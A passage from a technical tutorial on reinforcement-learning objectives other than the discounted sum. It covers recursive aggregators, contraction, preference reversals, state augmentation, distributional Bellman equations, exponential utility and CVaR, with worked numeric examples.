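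Their condition on the dynamics, Condition D, is that the next state depends on the history only through a statistic that the agent can update step by step. In a Markov decision process, that statistic is the current state. If the office robot from the first example could not read its battery, the statistic would be a *belief state*, a probability for each possible charge, which the robot updates after every action and observation. In ordinary probability theory such a statistic always exists, because the complete history is one, so the useful question is whether a much smaller statistic would be enough.

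Condition R requires the return to break up into local returns, one per step, joined by an associative operation $\oplus$ such as addition or the maximum. (Associative means that the grouping doesn't matter, as in $(2+5)+1 = 2+(5+1)$.) A local return may also depend on the past, again through a statistic that the agent can update. For the discounted sum, this statistic has to include the current discount $\gamma^t$.

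Condition A requires the treatment of uncertainty to fit the other two components in two ways. First, combining the scores over everything that can happen after each next state, and then over the next states, must give the same result as combining them all at once. Second, a known local return can be taken out of the calculation, as when the average of $5 + Y$ equals 5 plus the average of $Y$. Averaging meets both requirements when paired with addition but fails the second when paired with the maximum, because the average of $\max(5, Y)$ generally differs from the larger of 5 and the average of $Y$.

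If all three conditions hold, the value of a fixed policy satisfies a Bellman equation on a combined state that contains both statistics. To get the optimality equation, Rosas and colleagues also assume monotonicity, which means that a prospect at least as good as another in every possible outcome must have at least as high a combined value, and that joining the same local return to two values must not reverse their order. In a deterministic environment, monotonicity reduces to order preservation. Their proof requires only the version that permits ties, so the maximum and the minimum qualify.

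To show that the right-hand side of the equation is achievable, the proof constructs a policy that takes one action and then switches to the best policy for whatever history results. This works because policies can depend on the whole history.

The statistic in Tang and colleagues' theory summarises the rewards still to come, whereas the statistic in Condition R summarises what has already happened. The agent knows this history when it acts, so its policy can depend on the summary. The repair for preference reversals relies on this.

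### Contraction

The proof for order-preserving updates starts from terminal states, so it doesn't cover continuing tasks. These call for contraction as well. An update function is a contraction if there is a fixed $k$ below 1 such that, for every reward $r$ and any two statistics,

$$d(r \triangleright \tau_1,\; r \triangleright \tau_2) \le k\, d(\tau_1, \tau_2),$$

where $d$ measures distance.

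For the discounted sum this is immediate, because the reward cancels and the difference shrinks by $\gamma$. The discounted maximum takes a little more work. Let $m_1 \ge m_2$ be two guesses, and compare $\max(r, \gamma m_1)$ with $\max(r, \gamma m_2)$:

- If $r$ is at least $\gamma m_1$, both results equal $r$ and the difference is 0.
- If $r$ is at most $\gamma m_2$, the reward plays no part and the difference is $\gamma(m_1 - m_2)$.
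- If $r$ lies between them, the difference is $\gamma m_1 - r$, which is less than $\gamma m_1 - \gamma m_2$.

In every case the difference is at most $\gamma(m_1 - m_2)$, so the discounted maximum contracts by a factor of $\gamma$. Changing the signs gives the same result for the discounted minimum.

A pass over all the states then multiplies the largest gap between two sets of guesses by at most $\gamma$. If both sets solved the equation, the pass would leave them unchanged, so their largest gap $D$ would satisfy $D \le \gamma D$. If $D$ is finite, it must be 0. The gap can be infinite, because Tang and colleagues allow infinite statistics for the maximum, and $v = \infty$ solves $v = \max(r, \gamma v)$. The solution is unique among bounded values, and a planner that starts from bounded values keeps them bounded.

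Taking the best action in each state preserves the contraction as long as the distance between statistics is compatible with their ranking. Tang and colleagues require that a statistic ranked between two others be no farther from either of them than they are from each other. Ordinary numbers satisfy this condition. The theorem that follows, on the uniqueness of the solution to the optimality equation, again doesn't mention order preservation.

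The notion of distance between statistics is very flexible, and the choice of distance affects what uniqueness means. If we measure distance by the difference in scores, different statistics can be at distance 0, as (1, 1) and (2, 2) are when the score is the mean. The theorem then guarantees only that any two solutions have equal scores.

### What happens on a loop without discounting

Without a discount, the update for the maximum is no longer a contraction, and the equation for a loop has many solutions, as with the robot that waits forever. If the reward on the loop is 0, the equation is $v = \max(0, v)$, which every $v \ge 0$ satisfies.

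The error affects behaviour once the agent has a way to exit. Suppose it can either stay, for a reward of 0, or leave, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The equation becomes $v = \max(0, v, 5)$, and any $v$ of at least 5 solves it. If the initial guess is 10, staying appears to be worth 10 and leaving 5, so the guess remains 10 after every pass. An agent that acts on this value stays forever and collects only zeros. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the guesses go from 10 to 8, 6.4, 5.12 and then 5, and the agent leaves.

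Without a discount, even the correct value is not enough to find the best policy. At $v = 5$, staying and leaving are both worth 5, because the agent can always leave later. An agent that breaks the tie by staying will stay at every step and never collect the 5. Discounting removes the tie by making staying worth 4.

If the task has a time limit and the state includes the time remaining, these problems disappear.

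### When every policy scores zero

Contraction guarantees a unique solution, but that solution may be useless for choosing a policy. In a continuing task with bounded positive rewards, for example, every policy has a discounted minimum of 0, so every policy is optimal. A constant reward of 3 with $\gamma = 0.8$ gives discounted rewards of 3, 2.4, 1.92, 1.54 and so on. These approach 0, so the score is 0, the largest number that none of them falls below. A constant reward of 1 gets the same score.

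For any positive $r$, the equation $v = \min(r, \gamma v)$ has the solution $v = 0$. The update preserves order and contracts, and repeating it converges to the right value, but that value contains no information about which action to take.

The discounted maximum has the corresponding fault when every reward is negative. If one machine has a reward of −1 at every step and another has −100, the discounted rewards of both rise toward 0. The objective is meant to score each stream by its best moment, but it gives both machines a score of 0.

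With the discounted sum, a designer can add the same constant to every reward in a continuing task without changing which policy is best, since every value shifts by the same amount. With the discounted minimum, such a shift can determine whether the objective ranks policies sensibly. Subtracting 4 from the rewards in the example turns the constant streams of 3 and 1 into streams of −1 and −3. Their discounted minima are also −1 and −3, so the better stream ranks higher. The position of zero matters for these aggregators because discounting pulls every reward toward it.

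Removing the discount also makes the minimum informative again, with scores of 3 and 1, but the contraction is lost. For a loop with reward $r$, every $v$ up to $r$ solves $v = \min(r, v)$. This matters less when episodes end. Tang and colleagues use the undiscounted minimum in their lunar-lander and walking-robot simulations, all of which have time limits. In such tasks, a discount would have the side effect of favouring short episodes, because it shrinks later positive rewards.

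### A contraction that reverses the order

The undiscounted maximum preserves order without contracting. The opposite case is an aggregator with the update

$$r \triangleright v = r - \gamma v,$$

which scores a sequence of rewards as $r_1 - \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 - \dots$ It contracts by $\gamma$, because the difference between two results is $\gamma$ times the difference between the inputs, apart from its sign. But the minus sign reverses every strict preference, so a better continuation always becomes a worse one.

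Suppose state A has one action, which gives 0 and leads to B, and B offers a final reward of 1 or 3. Let $\gamma = 0.8$. From B the better choice is 3. From A, the plan that ends with 3 scores $0 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.4$, and the plan that ends with 1 scores −0.8, so the better choice is 1. The optimality equation,

$$v(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) - \gamma\, v(s') \,\big],$$

has exactly one solution, with 3 for B and −2.4 for A. Repeated updating finds it from any starting guess. It is still the wrong value for an agent that starts in A and makes both choices.

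It is the right value for a different problem, a two-player zero-sum game in which the players take turns. Each move wins $r$ from the opponent, and $v(s)$ is the value of the position for the player about to move. After a move it is the opponent's turn, so the value of the next position counts against the player who just moved. The equation above is the optimality equation of this game. The second player takes the 3, and the first player loses 2.4 in discounted terms. The equation assumes that whoever acts in B wants the best score *from B*, which is true in this game.

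A preference reversal puts a single agent in a similar position. The choice that maximises the score from B can work against the plan that was best from A, as if an agent with other aims were choosing in B.

For the alternating sum, the only extra information the agent needs is whether the number of steps so far is even or odd. Adding this to the state turns the objective into an ordinary discounted sum in which rewards at odd steps have their signs flipped. The equation for the larger state space does find the best plan, which has a value of −0.8 from A.

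### Putting past rewards into the state

*State augmentation* generalises this step by adding a summary of the past rewards to the state. For the student, the summary is the number of marks so far and their sum. B with no marks and B with a single 0 are then different states, so a policy can choose the single exam in one and the series in the other. No policy was best everywhere in the original problem because a policy that depends only on being in B has to choose the same action in both situations.

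Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general construction. The program keeps a running score, meaning the score of the rewards received so far, and after each step it pays the agent the *change* in that score as an ordinary reward. Take rewards of 3, 1 and 5:

| Reward | Running maximum | Paid | Running minimum | Paid | Running mean | Paid |
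|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total paid** | | **5** | | **1** | | **3** |

The payments always add up to the final score, because each running score except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the maximum, the payment is $\max(0, r - h)$, where $h$ is the largest reward so far. The state has to include $h$, since otherwise the payment would depend on something outside the state and the process would no longer be Markov. The result is a standard Markov decision process with a plain sum. In terms of Condition R, $\oplus$ is addition, and the local returns now contain the dependence on the past.

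For a student in B with a single mark of 0, the single exam now gives a reward of 0.5 and the series gives a total of 0.82. For a student in B with no marks, the single exam gives 1 and the series gives 0.9. Both comparisons are correct, and the update is ordinary addition, which preserves order.

Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected sum of rewards in the new process equals the expected score for every policy, in both random and deterministic environments. The best policy for the new process is therefore best for the original objective, and existing guarantees, such as the convergence of Q-learning, still apply. When outcomes are random, the agent may need the extra information even if the aggregator is order-preserving. In one of their examples, the first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent then chooses between two actions, and the aim is to maximize the expected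 minimum reward. After a −1, only rewards below −1 can still change the minimum, so the best action is different from the best action after a 1.

The construction is a thin layer between the environment and the learning program, and neither needs to change. Nägele and colleagues also report that it performed slightly better than Cui and Yu's method even in the deterministic setting for which that method was designed.

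### What augmentation costs

Adding the summary to the state makes the state space larger. Suppose a task has 10 states, lasts 30 steps, and gives rewards of 0 or 1. For the maximum, the summary takes only three values (no reward yet, 0, or 1), so there are at most 30 augmented states. For the mean, the summary is a count and a sum, which have 465 possible combinations before the last decision, so there are up to 4,650 augmented states. Storing the full list of past rewards would work for any aggregator, but there would be about a billion possible lists, as many as the sequences that Bellman's method was meant to avoid.

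Nägele and colleagues acknowledge that storing the full list makes the state grow with the length of the episode, and they give conditions under which a summary of constant size is enough. Such a summary is enough for all the objectives they study, with one number for the maximum, two for the mean and three for the Sharpe ratio. But limiting how many numbers the summary contains doesn't limit how many states there are. If rewards vary continuously, so does the running score, and the agent needs a neural network or some other approximation to generalise across running scores.

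Tang and colleagues present leaving the state space unchanged as an advantage of their approach, and they warn that enlarging it can change the optimisation problem the agent faces. This is an advantage for the maximum in a deterministic environment, because the best continuation doesn't depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. For the mean, leaving the state space unchanged makes the guarantee fail, because the original state doesn't contain enough information to choose the best action.

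In a deterministic environment, a planner can also avoid reversals by keeping more continuations instead of enlarging the state. For the mean, it can store the highest sum for each possible number of remaining rewards. If two continuations have the same length, the one with the larger sum gives the higher mean whatever rewards came before, so the planner can safely discard the other. In B the planner would keep both (1, 1) and (10, 9), and in A it would find the mean of 0.82. This method stores up to one entry per remaining step in every state, and the agent has to remember which plan it is following.

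Neither repair makes up for a missing contraction. When the state includes the running maximum, a loop that never raises it gives a reward of 0, so the loop's equation is $v = 0 + v$, which any number solves. Nägele and colleagues state their construction for undiscounted episodes that end, where this doesn't matter.

Discounting the increases in the running maximum restores the contraction but changes the objective. For the rewards 3, 1, 5, the increases are 3, 0 and 2, and with $\gamma = 0.8$ their discounted sum is $3 + 0 + 1.28 = 4.28$. The maximum of the original rewards is 5, and their discounted maximum is 3.2. An agent trained on this sum would prefer a single reward of 4.5 to the sequence 3, 1, 5, even though the sequence has the higher maximum.

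### The aggregators compared

The table shows the results of both tests for each aggregator, with $\gamma$ below 1 wherever there is a discount. "Contracts" refers to the ordinary distance between the numbers in the statistic. For aggregators that don't preserve order, the last column gives a reversal or the reason one always occurs. Higher scores are better except for the variance, where lower is better.

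| Aggregator | Preserves order | Contracts | Consequence or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | yes | yes | equation finds the best policy, also in continuing tasks |
| Undiscounted sum | yes | no | total can be infinite in a continuing task |
| Discounted maximum | yes | yes | always 0 in a continuing task with only negative rewards |
| Undiscounted maximum | yes | no | many solutions on a loop |
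| Discounted minimum | yes | yes | always 0 in a continuing task with only positive rewards |
| Undiscounted minimum | yes | no | many solutions on a loop |
| Log-sum-exp | yes | no | grows without limit: $n$ rewards of 0 give $\log n$ |
| Alternating sum, $r - \gamma v$ | no | yes | reverses every strict preference |
| Sum plus maximum, undiscounted | no | no | 6 before (5) and (3, 3): 10 and 9 become 17 and 18 |
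| Mean | no | no | 0 before (1) and ten rewards of 0.9: 1 and 0.9 become 0.5 and 0.82 |
| Range | no | no | 0 before (0, 3) and (10, 12): 3 and 2 become 3 and 12 |
| Variance | no | no | 1 before (6) and (1, 1.2): 0 and 0.01 become 6.25 and 0.009 |
| Second-largest reward | no | no | 8 before (5, 4) and (9, 3): 4 and 3 become 5 and 8 |
| Sharpe ratio | no | no | 2 before (1, 3) and (4, 10): 2 and 2.33 become 2.45 and 1.57 |

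## Random outcomes: averaging before or after aggregation

In a deterministic environment, a policy produces one sequence of rewards from each state, and the aggregator gives that sequence one score. If the transitions, the rewards or the policy's choices are random, the same policy can produce many sequences. The designer can then score each whole sequence and average the scores, which gives the *expected aggregate*, or average the reward at each step and aggregate those averages, which gives the *aggregate of expectations*.

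### Why the sum is special

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent receives the rewards 2 and 6 or the rewards 8 and 0.

| | First reward | Second reward | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Tails | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | **5** | **3** | **8** | **7** |

The order makes no difference for the sum. The two sums average 8, and the average rewards, 5 and 3, also add up to 8. The order does matter for the maximum, because the two maxima average 7 but the larger average reward is 5.

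The sum behaves this way in every process, because the average of $R + \gamma G$ is the average of $R$ plus $\gamma$ times the average of $G$, even when $R$ and $G$ depend on each other. The ordinary Bellman equation relies on this property, which lets a program store one average per state instead of the return's full distribution.

Any update that only multiplies the statistic by a fixed number and adds something to it has the same property. The update for the mean does this, adding 1 to the count and the reward to the sum. But averaging early still gives the wrong answer, because the post-processing divides the sum by the count. If an episode has either one reward of 10 or four rewards of 0, with equal probability, the mean reward is 10 or 0, which averages 5. The average statistic is a count of 2.5 and a sum of 5, which gives a mean of 2.

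### A sure 6 or a gamble

Suppose an agent has already received a reward of 5 and has one decision left. It can take a certain reward of 6, or a gamble that gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. The aggregator is the undiscounted maximum.

| Choice | Average reward | Aggregate of expectations | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 6 | 6 | max(5, 6) = **6** | 6 |
| 10 or 0 | 5 | max(5, 5) = 5 | (10 + 5)/2 = **7.5** |

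The sure 6 has the higher aggregate of expectations, but the gamble has the higher expected maximum. If the gamble fails, the agent still has its 5, so it risks ending up only 1 below the sure 6 for a chance at 10.

A policy that depends only on the present state can't take this into account. The expected maximum of the rewards still to come is 6 for the sure option and 5 for the gamble, so the agent takes the sure 6. In a deterministic environment, the agent could safely ignore past rewards with this aggregator because the maximum preserves order. With random outcomes, the best continuation can depend on the rewards already collected, and then the agent needs state augmentation to choose correctly.

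The part of Rosas and colleagues' Condition A that fails here concerns taking a known reward out of the average. Let $F$ be the rule for combining random outcomes, $u$ a known local return, $Y$ the random score of what follows, and $\oplus$ the operation that joins the two. There must be some operation $\odot$ with

$$F[\,u \oplus Y\,] = u \odot F[\,Y\,].$$

For the sum and the ordinary average, $\odot$ is addition. For the expected maximum, no operation can serve as $\odot$. A sure 5 and the gamble both have an average of 5, but when each is combined with a known reward of 5, the expected maximum is 5 for the sure 5 and 7.5 for the gamble. The operation $\odot$ would have to return both 5 and 7.5 from the same two inputs, 5 and 5.

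### The recursion that computes neither

An obvious way to adapt the Bellman equation is to replace the plus sign with a maximum and leave the average where it is:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(R,\; \gamma\, v_\pi(S'))\big],$$

where $R$ is the next reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random outcomes. This nested recursion averages at every step, and in general it gives a third quantity. Let the first reward be 2 or 8 and the second 0 or 10, each with equal probability and independently, without discounting.

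| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of expectations | max(5, 5) | 5 |
| Nested recursion | average of max(2, 5) and max(8, 5) | 6.5 |
| Expected maximum | average of max(2, 0), max(2, 10), max(8, 0) and max(8, 10) | 7.5 |

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) traces the history of this recursion. The first attempt at reinforcement learning for the maximum, in 2006, mistakenly swapped the average and the maximum. A 2020 correction derived the nested recursion and proved that it is a contraction when there is a discount, so repeated updates converge. However, the value they converge to equals the expected maximum only when nothing is random.

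Their counterexample has the same structure as the sure 6 and the gamble. After a first reward of 6, one policy receives 12 or 0 and another receives 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. The expected maxima are 9 and 8, so the first policy is better. The nested recursion averages the second reward before comparing it with the 6. This gives values of 6 and 8, so it ranks the second policy higher.

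For a fixed policy, the nested recursion can only underestimate the expected maximum, because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages (Jensen's inequality). Similarly, it can only overestimate the expected minimum. An agent that has received a 5 and then takes the gamble has an expected minimum of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, but the nested recursion gives min(5, 5) = 5. A designer who chose the minimum out of caution would therefore get estimates that are too optimistic.

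### When each objective makes sense

Tang and colleagues argue that the expected aggregate and the aggregate of expectations are both valid objectives, and that the choice depends on the application. For example, the expected aggregate suits a chemist who tests compounds one after another, sees each result and keeps the best one, because the relevant quantity is the average of the best result.

The aggregate of expectations makes sense when each step matters separately and the process repeats many times. Suppose a bus route has two stops, and the reward at each is the quality of service there. Under one timetable, the bus skips a randomly chosen stop each day, so the service is 10 at one stop and 0 at the other. Under another, both stops get 4 every day. The minimum of the expectations is 5 for the first timetable and 4 for the second, so passengers who always use the same stop are better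 off in the long run with the first. The expected minimum is 0 for the first and 4 for the second, so an operator who has to answer for the worst stop each day should prefer the second.

In other cases, the aggregate of expectations is a strange objective. If a coin toss decides whether an agent receives 10 and then 0, or 0 and then 10, the average reward at each step is 5, so the maximum of expectations is 5, even though the agent receives a 10 either way. This objective is also awkward to compute with a recursion over states. After the coin toss, the agent is in one of two states, each with a maximum of 10, and averaging the two gives 10 instead of 5. The average reward at step 2 depends on all the states the agent might be in at that time, so it can't be computed from any one of them alone.

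### Carrying the whole distribution

To compute the expected aggregate exactly for a given policy, we can postpone the averaging until the end. The program stores a probability distribution of the statistic for each state instead of a single statistic. The recursion becomes the *distributional Bellman equation*,

$$\tau_\pi(s) \overset{D}{=} R \triangleright \tau_\pi(S'),$$

where $\overset{D}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. To draw a sample of the statistic for $s$, we draw a reward and a next state, draw a statistic from the distribution for that next state, and apply the update function. Post-processing then includes the average over outcomes.

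For the agent that collects a 5 and then gambles, the calculation again runs backward:

| Reward added | Distribution of the maximum |
|---|---|
| none yet | $-\infty$ with certainty |
| gamble | 10 or 0, 50% each |
| 5 | 10 or 5, 50% each |

The average of the last row is 7.5, the correct expected maximum. The method isn't specific to the maximum, so it can evaluate a policy under any recursive aggregator. For the variance over time steps, the program would store a joint distribution of the count, the sum and the sum of squares.

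Storing distributions is expensive. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, note that the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so some approximation is unavoidable. A common one replaces each distribution with $N$ equally likely values, placed at evenly spaced quantiles. For the undiscounted sum over $H$ steps, they prove that the accumulated error is at most

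$$\frac{H^2 \Delta_R}{2N},$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the length of the interval that contains the rewards. The error here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. In a test with 70 steps, rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 values per distribution, the bound is 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 70. The errors they measured were about half as large as the bound.

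### What the theory covers

For random environments, Tang and colleagues derive the distributional Bellman equation for any recursive aggregator, for both states and state-action pairs. This equation is the counterpart of the theorem for deterministic environments and is used to evaluate a given policy. They do not extend their theorems on uniqueness or optimal policies to random environments. They also leave open how to measure distances between distributions of statistics, how to rank these distributions, and when the stochastic updates contract.

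At least one of these gaps is easy to narrow. Suppose the update contracts by a factor $k$, as the discounted maximum does with $k = \gamma$, and we have two sets of bounded guesses for the distributions. In each next state, we pair outcomes from the two guesses to make the average difference between them as small as possible. Updating both outcomes in a pair with the same reward multiplies their difference by at most $k$, and averaging over next states can't increase the largest average difference. Evaluation of a fixed policy is therefore still a contraction in the Wasserstein distance.

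Choosing the best policy is harder, even for the discounted sum. Tang and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Bellemare and co-authors that the distributional optimality update does not contract in any distance between distributions, although the averages converge. One reason is that choices with the same average can have different distributions. For example, a program that maximises the average may switch forever between a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0, and the stored distribution switches too.

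The experiments raise a related problem. Tang and colleagues train some of their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that gradually adjusts the probability of each action. Because the policy is random, the reward sequences are random even in a deterministic environment. In an appendix, they say their PPO variant therefore "effectively optimizes the aggregated expected rewards". They defend this as a meaningful objective and leave optimising the expected aggregate to future work.

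The pseudocode suggests this description is only approximate. The value network is trained to minimize the squared error in predicting the scores of complete sampled reward sequences, so its best prediction is the average score, which is the expected aggregate of the remaining rewards. When the algorithm judges an action by one observed reward and the network's estimate for the next state, it uses something closer to the nested recursion. In either case the policy depends only on the present state, so an agent that has already received a 5 would still take the sure 6.

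### Risk across outcomes and variation across steps

Random outcomes also introduce a second kind of variability. The variance in the earlier table of aggregators measures how much the rewards differ from step to step within one sequence. Risk, in the usual sense, concerns how much the total differs from one outcome to another. Compare two policies, each with two rewards and an average total of 10:

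| Policy | Possible rewards | Variance over steps, averaged | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0, 10 with certainty | 25 | 0 |
| Risky | 0, 0 or 10, 10, 50% each | 0 | 100 |

The uneven policy suits an investor who needs a fixed sum at the end, while the risky one suits someone who needs the same income every month and doesn't mind not knowing in advance how much it will be.

Averaging statistics before post-processing them can make the two kinds indistinguishable. For the risky policy, the statistic for the variance, $(n, S, Q)$, is (2, 0, 0) or (2, 20, 200). The average is (2, 10, 100), and post-processing gives 100/2 − (10/2)² = 25, the same as for the uneven policy. If the program instead stores the count, mean and variance, as in Welford's method, the two statistics are (2, 0, 0) and (2, 10, 0). Their average is (2, 5, 0), which gives the correct variance over steps,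 0. In a deterministic environment the two forms differ only in rounding error. Tang and colleagues' version of Q-learning moves a stored statistic a little toward each new one, which amounts to averaging. In a random environment, its result could therefore depend on which form the programmer chose.

### Which attitudes to risk have a Bellman equation

Most work on risk keeps the sum as the aggregator and replaces the average over outcomes with something else. A natural choice is an *expected utility*, the average of $f(\text{return})$ for some function $f$. If $f$ is the square root, each further unit of return adds less utility, so the agent avoids risk. But its choices then depend on what it has already earned. Suppose it can take a sure 5 or an even chance of 16 or 0:

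| Earlier reward | Sure 5 | 16 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = **2.24** | (4 + 0)/2 = 2 |
| 9 | √14 = 3.74 | (5 + 3)/2 = **4** |

With the plain sum as the aggregator, the agent's preference reverses. It prefers the sure 5 when it has accumulated no reward, but prefers the gamble after a reward of 9.

One family of utilities avoids the problem. The *exponential utility* of a random return $Z$ is

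$$U_\lambda(Z) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big].$$

The agent avoids risk when $\lambda$ is negative and seeks it when $\lambda$ is positive. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. The formula has the same form as the log-sum-exp aggregator but combines outcomes instead of time steps.

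Since $e^{\lambda(r + Z)} = e^{\lambda r} e^{\lambda Z}$, a known reward $r$ factors out of the average, and the logarithm turns the product back into a sum, so $U_\lambda(r + Z) = r + U_\lambda(Z)$. An earlier reward therefore adds the same amount to the value of every option. With $\lambda = -0.1$, an even chance of 20 or 0 is worth 5.66, so an agent prefers a sure 6. After an earlier reward of 9, the two options are worth 14.66 and 15, and the agent still prefers the sure 6.

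The resulting optimality equation, for rewards that are not themselves random, is

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\lambda v_*(s')} \Big].$$

Marthe and colleagues credit it to Howard and Matheson (1972). With a discount, however, $U_\lambda(r + \gamma Z) = r + \gamma\, U_{\lambda\gamma}(Z)$, so the agent has to use $\lambda\gamma$ at the next step, $\lambda\gamma^2$ at the one after, and so on. Its attitude to risk therefore changes over time, and the best action depends on the time step as well as the state.

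Rosas and colleagues use Condition A to explain why the family is special. We can turn any increasing utility into a rule for combining outcomes by averaging the outcomes' utilities and converting the result back into units of return. For sums, a known reward can be moved outside such a rule only if the utility is exponential or, in the limit, linear.

### Evaluating is easier than optimising

It's possible to compute more risk measures than it's possible to optimise in this way. The average square of the return, for instance, has a recursion as long as the program also carries the average:

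$$\mathbb{E}[(r+Z)^2] = r^2 + 2r\,\mathbb{E}[Z] + \mathbb{E}[Z^2].$$

These two numbers give the variance of the return. A set of statistics is *Bellman closed* if, in any environment, a program can compute all of them for a state from the next reward and the same statistics for the next states. Rowland and co-authors introduced this idea in 2019 and, according to Marthe and colleagues, showed that without discounting the only Bellman-closed families of utilities are those of the form $x^\ell e^{\lambda x}$, with $\ell$ running from 0 up to some limit. These include the average, the average square and higher powers, and exponential utilities. Quantiles do not belong to any known closed set.

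Optimisation is more restrictive because a planner has to discard continuations based on a single score. For undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, Marthe and colleagues prove that dynamic programming can optimise only linear and exponential utilities exactly. They also find that carrying the whole distribution does not enlarge this class. A full distribution gives the exact score of every continuation from the present state, but the planner can still discard the wrong one if earlier rewards or other branches change the ranking. The student choosing exams had the same problem despite having an exact count and sum.

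### Conditional value-at-risk

The *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), a popular risk measure outside this class, is the average return in the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. With $\tau = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and smaller values put more weight on bad outcomes. Tang and colleagues list CVaR among the measures for future work.

CVaR can cause a preference reversal even when there are no earlier rewards. Suppose the agent first tosses a coin, receiving 10 on heads and, on tails, choosing between a sure 4 and an even chance of 2 or 20. With $\tau = 0.5$, CVaR averages the worst half of outcomes.

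| Seen from | Sure 4 | 2 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| After tails | **4** | 2 |
| Before the toss | 4 | (2 + 10)/2 = **6** |

After tails, the worst half of the gamble is the 2, so the sure 4 is better. Before the toss, the gamble gives 2 with probability 25%, 10 with probability 50% and 20 with probability 25%. Its worst half is made up equally of 2s and 10s and averages 6. With the sure 4, the worst half is 4, so the gamble is better. The best plan after tails therefore depends on what the agent would have received after heads, even though heads can no longer happen.

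Computing CVaR state by state and then taking the CVaR of the results gives a different objective. If the policy takes the gamble, this nested calculation gives 2 after tails and 10 after heads. The worse half of those two values is 2, but the true CVaR is 6. A designer can still choose the nested value as an objective, but it is not the average of the worst half of outcomes.

### Adding a target and the rewards so far

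A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 offers a way around the difficulty. For a return $G$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_b \Big[\, b - \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\, 0)\big] \Big].$$

For a fixed target $b$, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below the target. This is an expected utility, which the agent can optimise if the state includes its remaining distance to the target. Bäuerle and Ott used this method in 2011 to optimise CVaR in Markov decision processes. In the coin example with $b = 10$, the sure 4 falls short by 6, and the gamble falls short by 8 or 0, an average of 4, so the agent correctly gambles. The score is 10 − 2 × (0.25 × 8) = 6. With $b = 4$, the agent takes the sure 4 and scores 4. A search over targets finds that 10 is best.

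Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, build a general method from this idea. They call the quantity that Bäuerle and Ott added to the state the *stock*. It starts at a value the designer chooses, such as minus the target, and after each reward it changes according to

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the stock is the starting value plus the rewards so far. With discounting, dividing by the discount factor converts the stock into the next step's units. For example, if the agent is 10 short of its target and receives a reward of 2, it is 8 short in the current step's units. With a discount factor of 0.8, rewards at the next step are worth only 0.8 as much, so the agent needs 8 / 0.8 = 10 in the next step's units.

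The agent stores the full distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock, and chooses the action with the best score for stock plus return. In undiscounted tasks of limited length, this works for every expected utility, including the square root. This is consistent with the negative result of Marthe and colleagues, which concerns policies that may depend on the state and the time step but not on the rewards collected.

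Ávila Pires and colleagues also work out which objectives the method can handle. An objective must meet two conditions, which are also sufficient in tasks of limited length. The first is *indifference to mixtures*. If one set of continuations scores at least as well as another in every state, it must still do so when a random draw decides which state the agent is in. Every expected utility satisfies this condition, but CVaR does not. In the coin example, the plan with the sure 4 scores better after tails and equally well after heads, yet worse before the toss. The method therefore has to handle CVaR indirectly, through the target.

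The second is *indifference to $\gamma$*, which requires that multiplying all returns by the discount factor does not reverse a preference. Maximizing the probability that the return exceeds 1 violates this requirement. Under that objective, a certain return of 1.2 is better than an even chance of 2 or 0. With a discount factor of 0.8, the choice becomes a certain 0.96 or an even chance of 1.6 or 0, and the gamble is better.

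Continuing tasks require a further condition. Suppose the objective is the probability that the discounted return is above 0, and at each step the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or finish for a reward of 1. Any finite delay leaves a positive return, so waiting once more always looks as good as finishing, and an agent that breaks ties by waiting never finishes. The undiscounted maximum had the same problem on a loop, but here discounting doesn't help, because the objective depends only on whether the return is positive. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the score to change at most in proportion to the change in the distribution. They prove that this condition is sufficient, but whether it is necessary is an open question.

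For CVaR, they prove that a grid of targets gets as close to the optimum as desired, though the designer has to choose the grid's range case by case. They also consider the opposite measure, the average return in the *best* fraction of outcomes. This measure suits searches such as the discovery of new algorithms, where an exceptional result is very valuable and a poor one can be discarded.

Changing the starting stock can also give one agent different instructions. If each apple is worth 1 and the agent minimises the distance between its final stock and 0, it collects three apples when it starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea in small grid environments and in the video game Pong, where a single trained neural network reached various requested scores.

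The stock tracks a sum, but the approach extends to other aggregators in episodes that end. The rewards in the construction by Nägele and colleagues always add up to the final score, so the return of the new process has the same distribution as the original score. An agent that knows its running maximum and its target can then use the same method to optimise the CVaR of the maximum, or any expected utility of it.

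## Objectives that count only the best step: the discounted maximum

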